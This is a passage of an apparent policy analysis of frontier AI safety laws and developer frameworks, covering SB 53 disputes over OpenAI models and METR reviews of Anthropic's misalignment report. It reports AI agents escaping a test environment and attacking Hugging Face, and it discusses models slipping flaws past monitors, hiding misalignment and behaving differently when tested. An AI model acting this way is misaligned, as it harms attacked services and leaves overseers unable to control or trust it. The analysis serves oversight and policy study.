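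ARI also objects that California has no systematic way to find violations. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and therefore to reach only fairly egregious cases.

Supporters of the law can reply that a company announcing that it does nothing about nerve gas would immediately have to answer to its customers, investors and insurers. That pressure is real, and the ban on misleading statements makes it hard to avoid by making the policy sound stricter than it is. But a less extreme company can set a high threshold, describe it accurately and attract little attention.

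The two sides also disagree about minimum standards. Bailey worries that rules can't keep up, which is an argument against writing standards into a statute. ARI proposes letting an agency adjust which models, framework elements and incidents the law covers, and starting formal processes for setting standards. This deals with outdated rules, but an agency would still need to know what a good standard looks like, and nobody yet knows that for loss of control.

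ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and claims that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That is right about the three states but too broad if it includes Europe, where Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and signatories of the Code promise not to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. ARI's earlier paper had called New York's RAISE Act a better model because the version lawmakers first passed barred releases that posed unreasonable risks, but the 2026 amendment removed that bar. California's law also lost provisions, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes its weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

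Critics can also argue that developers may treat the list as all they need to cover. A company that has dealt with weapons, cyberattack and loss of control can present its work as complete, even if its model gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research though no law requires them to, which is evidence against this argument. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep those thresholds in the documents they describe as going beyond the law. The list hasn't stopped them from studying other risks, though it may have influenced which promises they let a state enforce.

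### How the frameworks have changed

If lists of domains constrain developers, their frameworks should have moved towards those domains after the Code appeared in July 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most did, but some commitments weakened over the same period.

| Developer | Earlier version | Main changes since | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Added loss of control, manipulation, and radiological and nuclear weapons in a second framework | EU Code |
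| Anthropic | Version 2.2, 2025 | Added a threshold for misaligned systems; added cyberattack and manipulation in a second framework; loosened its promise to pause | Law for the second framework, competition for the pause |
| Google DeepMind | Before September 2025 | Added manipulation; later merged misalignment with automated AI research | Partly the EU Code |
| Meta | February 2025 | Added loss of control; dropped an entry on scams run by a model | Unclear |
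| xAI | August 2025 | Adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, then the Code's approach | SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Amazon | February 2025 | No new version | None |

OpenAI is the clearest case of a law changing a framework. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code came out. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company's Frontier Governance Framework included harmful manipulation in May 2026. The new framework's four categories match the Code's four named risks, and OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three tiers in every category. It did not put persuasion back into the Preparedness Framework, as it probably would have if it had changed its mind about the danger.

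xAI's case is almost as clear, because the company wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with SB 53. Google DeepMind's is less so. It added manipulation two months after the Code was published, but it put the threshold in its main policy and ran experiments with thousands of people, which suggests that it also considered the risk worth studying for its own reasons.

Anthropic's changes offer evidence for both answers. Its earlier policy had thresholds for all CBRN weapons, while the current one covers only chemical and biological weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons now appear only in the compliance framework. The legal list therefore seems to have kept them in Anthropic's commitments after the company stopped prioritizing them.

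The law did not stop Anthropic from loosening its promise to pause development. Anthropic made that change in February 2026, the month after California could begin penalising companies for breaking their frameworks. Competition is a better explanation for the change than a desire for fewer enforceable promises, because the new conditions concern what Anthropic's competitors are doing, and Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in a separate document.

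The laws and the Code of Practice can't explain every change to developers' thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The laws and the Code all list chemical and biological weapons as a domain, but none of them lists automated AI research. None sets a level for chemical and biological weapons that could have forced Anthropic to change its threshold.

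Meta and Amazon provide the best evidence that naming domains doesn't limit developers' discretion. SB 53 names theft by false pretense, yet Meta's current framework has no threshold for the months-long automated scams that its first framework covered. Amazon has signed the EU Code, which requires tiers for loss of control, but its public framework has none. Amazon may have addressed the risk in a document for the AI Office, and it's unclear whether it had trained a model large enough to need a framework in California, but naming the domain has had no visible effect on its published policy.

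ARI claims that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. Anthropic's weaker pause promise fits this description, as does OpenAI's removal of persuasion, although OpenAI made that change before any of these texts took effect. The additions in the table show that outside standards did lead companies to add named risks to their documents, but the standards didn't prevent companies from weakening what they had promised to do about a risk.

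### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

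The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that a High rating should have triggered. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that California law required OpenAI to keep its promise to use them.

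OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

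OpenAI had an obvious interest in that clarification, which it gave on the day the rule would otherwise have delayed a product. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

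In OpenAI's favour, it had disclosed its interpretation publicly, and its safety advisers had reviewed the model. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A court might also hesitate to penalise a company for choosing one of two plausible readings.

No official outcome appears to have followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

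The argument had little to do with SB 53's list of risks. Both sides agreed that the model belonged in OpenAI's High category for cyberattack, but disagreed about a condition that only OpenAI could have written more clearly. If the law had required a separate threshold for loss of control, OpenAI would have had to decide in advance what level of autonomy was too high.

The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Nolan reports that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported them. But he noted that OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because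 the threshold refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the agents had found flaws of the most serious kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it accepted the Critical label. Johnston also asked whether the February defence still held, since the agents had worked on their own for days. The agents ran on different models, so their behaviour doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it does make the lack of a good test for autonomy look like a serious omission.

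### The missing loss-of-control tiers

A second accusation depended much more directly on a named domain. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. In its new framework, OpenAI had promised a risk tier for each model in each of the four categories, but it had published none for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini. The safety reports for those models had no sections for the four categories.

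OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. It told Forlini that it was confident it complied with SB 53, and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations. That answer is reasonable for cyberattack, where a Critical rating gives the public at least as much information as a tier would, but not for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for that risk. The gap was also embarrassing, since OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment two months earlier.

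Johnston's description of the law gives some support to both sides of the wider argument. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," he said, but a company must then follow them. OpenAI could apparently have written a framework with no tiers at all. Once it had promised tiers under four headings, which came from the EU Code, anyone could count the missing ones. This violation is much easier to spot than the one in February.

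OpenAI may still have defences. If it assigned tiers privately, the state would need to show that the company had promised to publish them or that its published summaries did not meet SB 53's requirements. The state's case over missing tiers would also be stronger on loss of control than on manipulation, which California's definition mostly excludes. If each model release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for three releases would be $3 million.

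The new framework may also have weakened OpenAI's older promise to follow its Preparedness Framework. In February, the Midas Project could treat the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. By July, Nolan was describing it as a voluntary commitment. A court might still treat it as binding, but OpenAI now has an argument against that, which it lacked in February.

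### What officials have enforced

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September he served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

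The lawsuit alleges inadequate safeguards, but SB 53 sets no standard of adequacy, which is the gap ARI identified. A state can often bring such a claim under general negligence or consumer protection laws, which do not list AI risks. The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that naming cyberattack or loss of control in SB 53 constrained OpenAI.

SB 53's incident rules did even less to limit developers' discretion. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers its failure to cover the first rogue AI hacks a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI originally opposed the law but has now asked California to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI is under investigation and has good reason to look cooperative, but its request makes it harder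 for other developers to argue that the current rules are too demanding.

In Europe, the Commission's October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents within two of the Code's named risks, but no fine or formal finding of a breach had followed by early December. The companies' reporting duties are uncertain even there, since putting cyberattack on a list of risks to assess doesn't settle which attacks a company has to report. Herbosch notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. He thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty to report is unclear.

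The most direct limits on releases in 2026 came from outside the four texts. According to ARI, in June the federal government in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. It constrained developers far more than a published threshold does, but companies had no published rule to plan around or challenge.

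### What an outsider can check about loss of control

Verification is hardest for loss of control, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine its case more closely than most developers have. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument in October. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

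Anthropic mainly argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and security would probably catch many of the covert attempts that did occur. It is least confident in its safeguards in the worst case, where a model is misaligned across nearly all situations without anyone knowing. Anthropic considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

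Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the reliability of the safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

Outside testers can check the claim about capabilities fairly directly. For example, they can tell a model to slip a flaw past a monitor, run the test 200 times and count how often the model succeeds. The EU Code requires capability tiers, which makes such testing easier because developers must define loss of control partly in terms of things that testers can observe. But the results go out of date quickly. If models are safe mainly because they aren't yet capable enough to do much harm, each improvement in their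 capabilities weakens the argument that they are safe.

Hidden misalignment is much harder to test for. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below 0.03%, by a standard statistical rule. Over ten million sessions a month, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a month. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work, and Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its report.

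*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that plans for outside auditing are more advanced than the science they depend on. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so auditors can't verify claims about that risk. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests.

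An outsider with enough access could in principle check the claim about safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view of a safeguard in a domain that every law names.

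The reviewers had limited access too, and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a reviewer whose client can block publication lacks an inspector's independence.

More access doesn't always produce more certainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had more access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. Much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from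 AI agents working inside companies. Participation was voluntary, so a company with worse results to hide could have stayed away.

Developers can miss their own failures even in biological and chemical weapons, the domain with the most established tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its past assessment of the risk from known weapons. The commentary also notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Under SB 53, neither change required Anthropic to withdraw a model or add a safeguard.

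Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to catch some of these problems. If a developer promises in its framework that classifiers will screen every conversation, an auditor can check the logs for any months when they didn't. If the developer promises to keep the risk of losing control of a model low, the auditor can confirm that it ran its tests and investigated its alerts, but will have no better way than METR had to tell whether a well-behaved model would keep behaving well.
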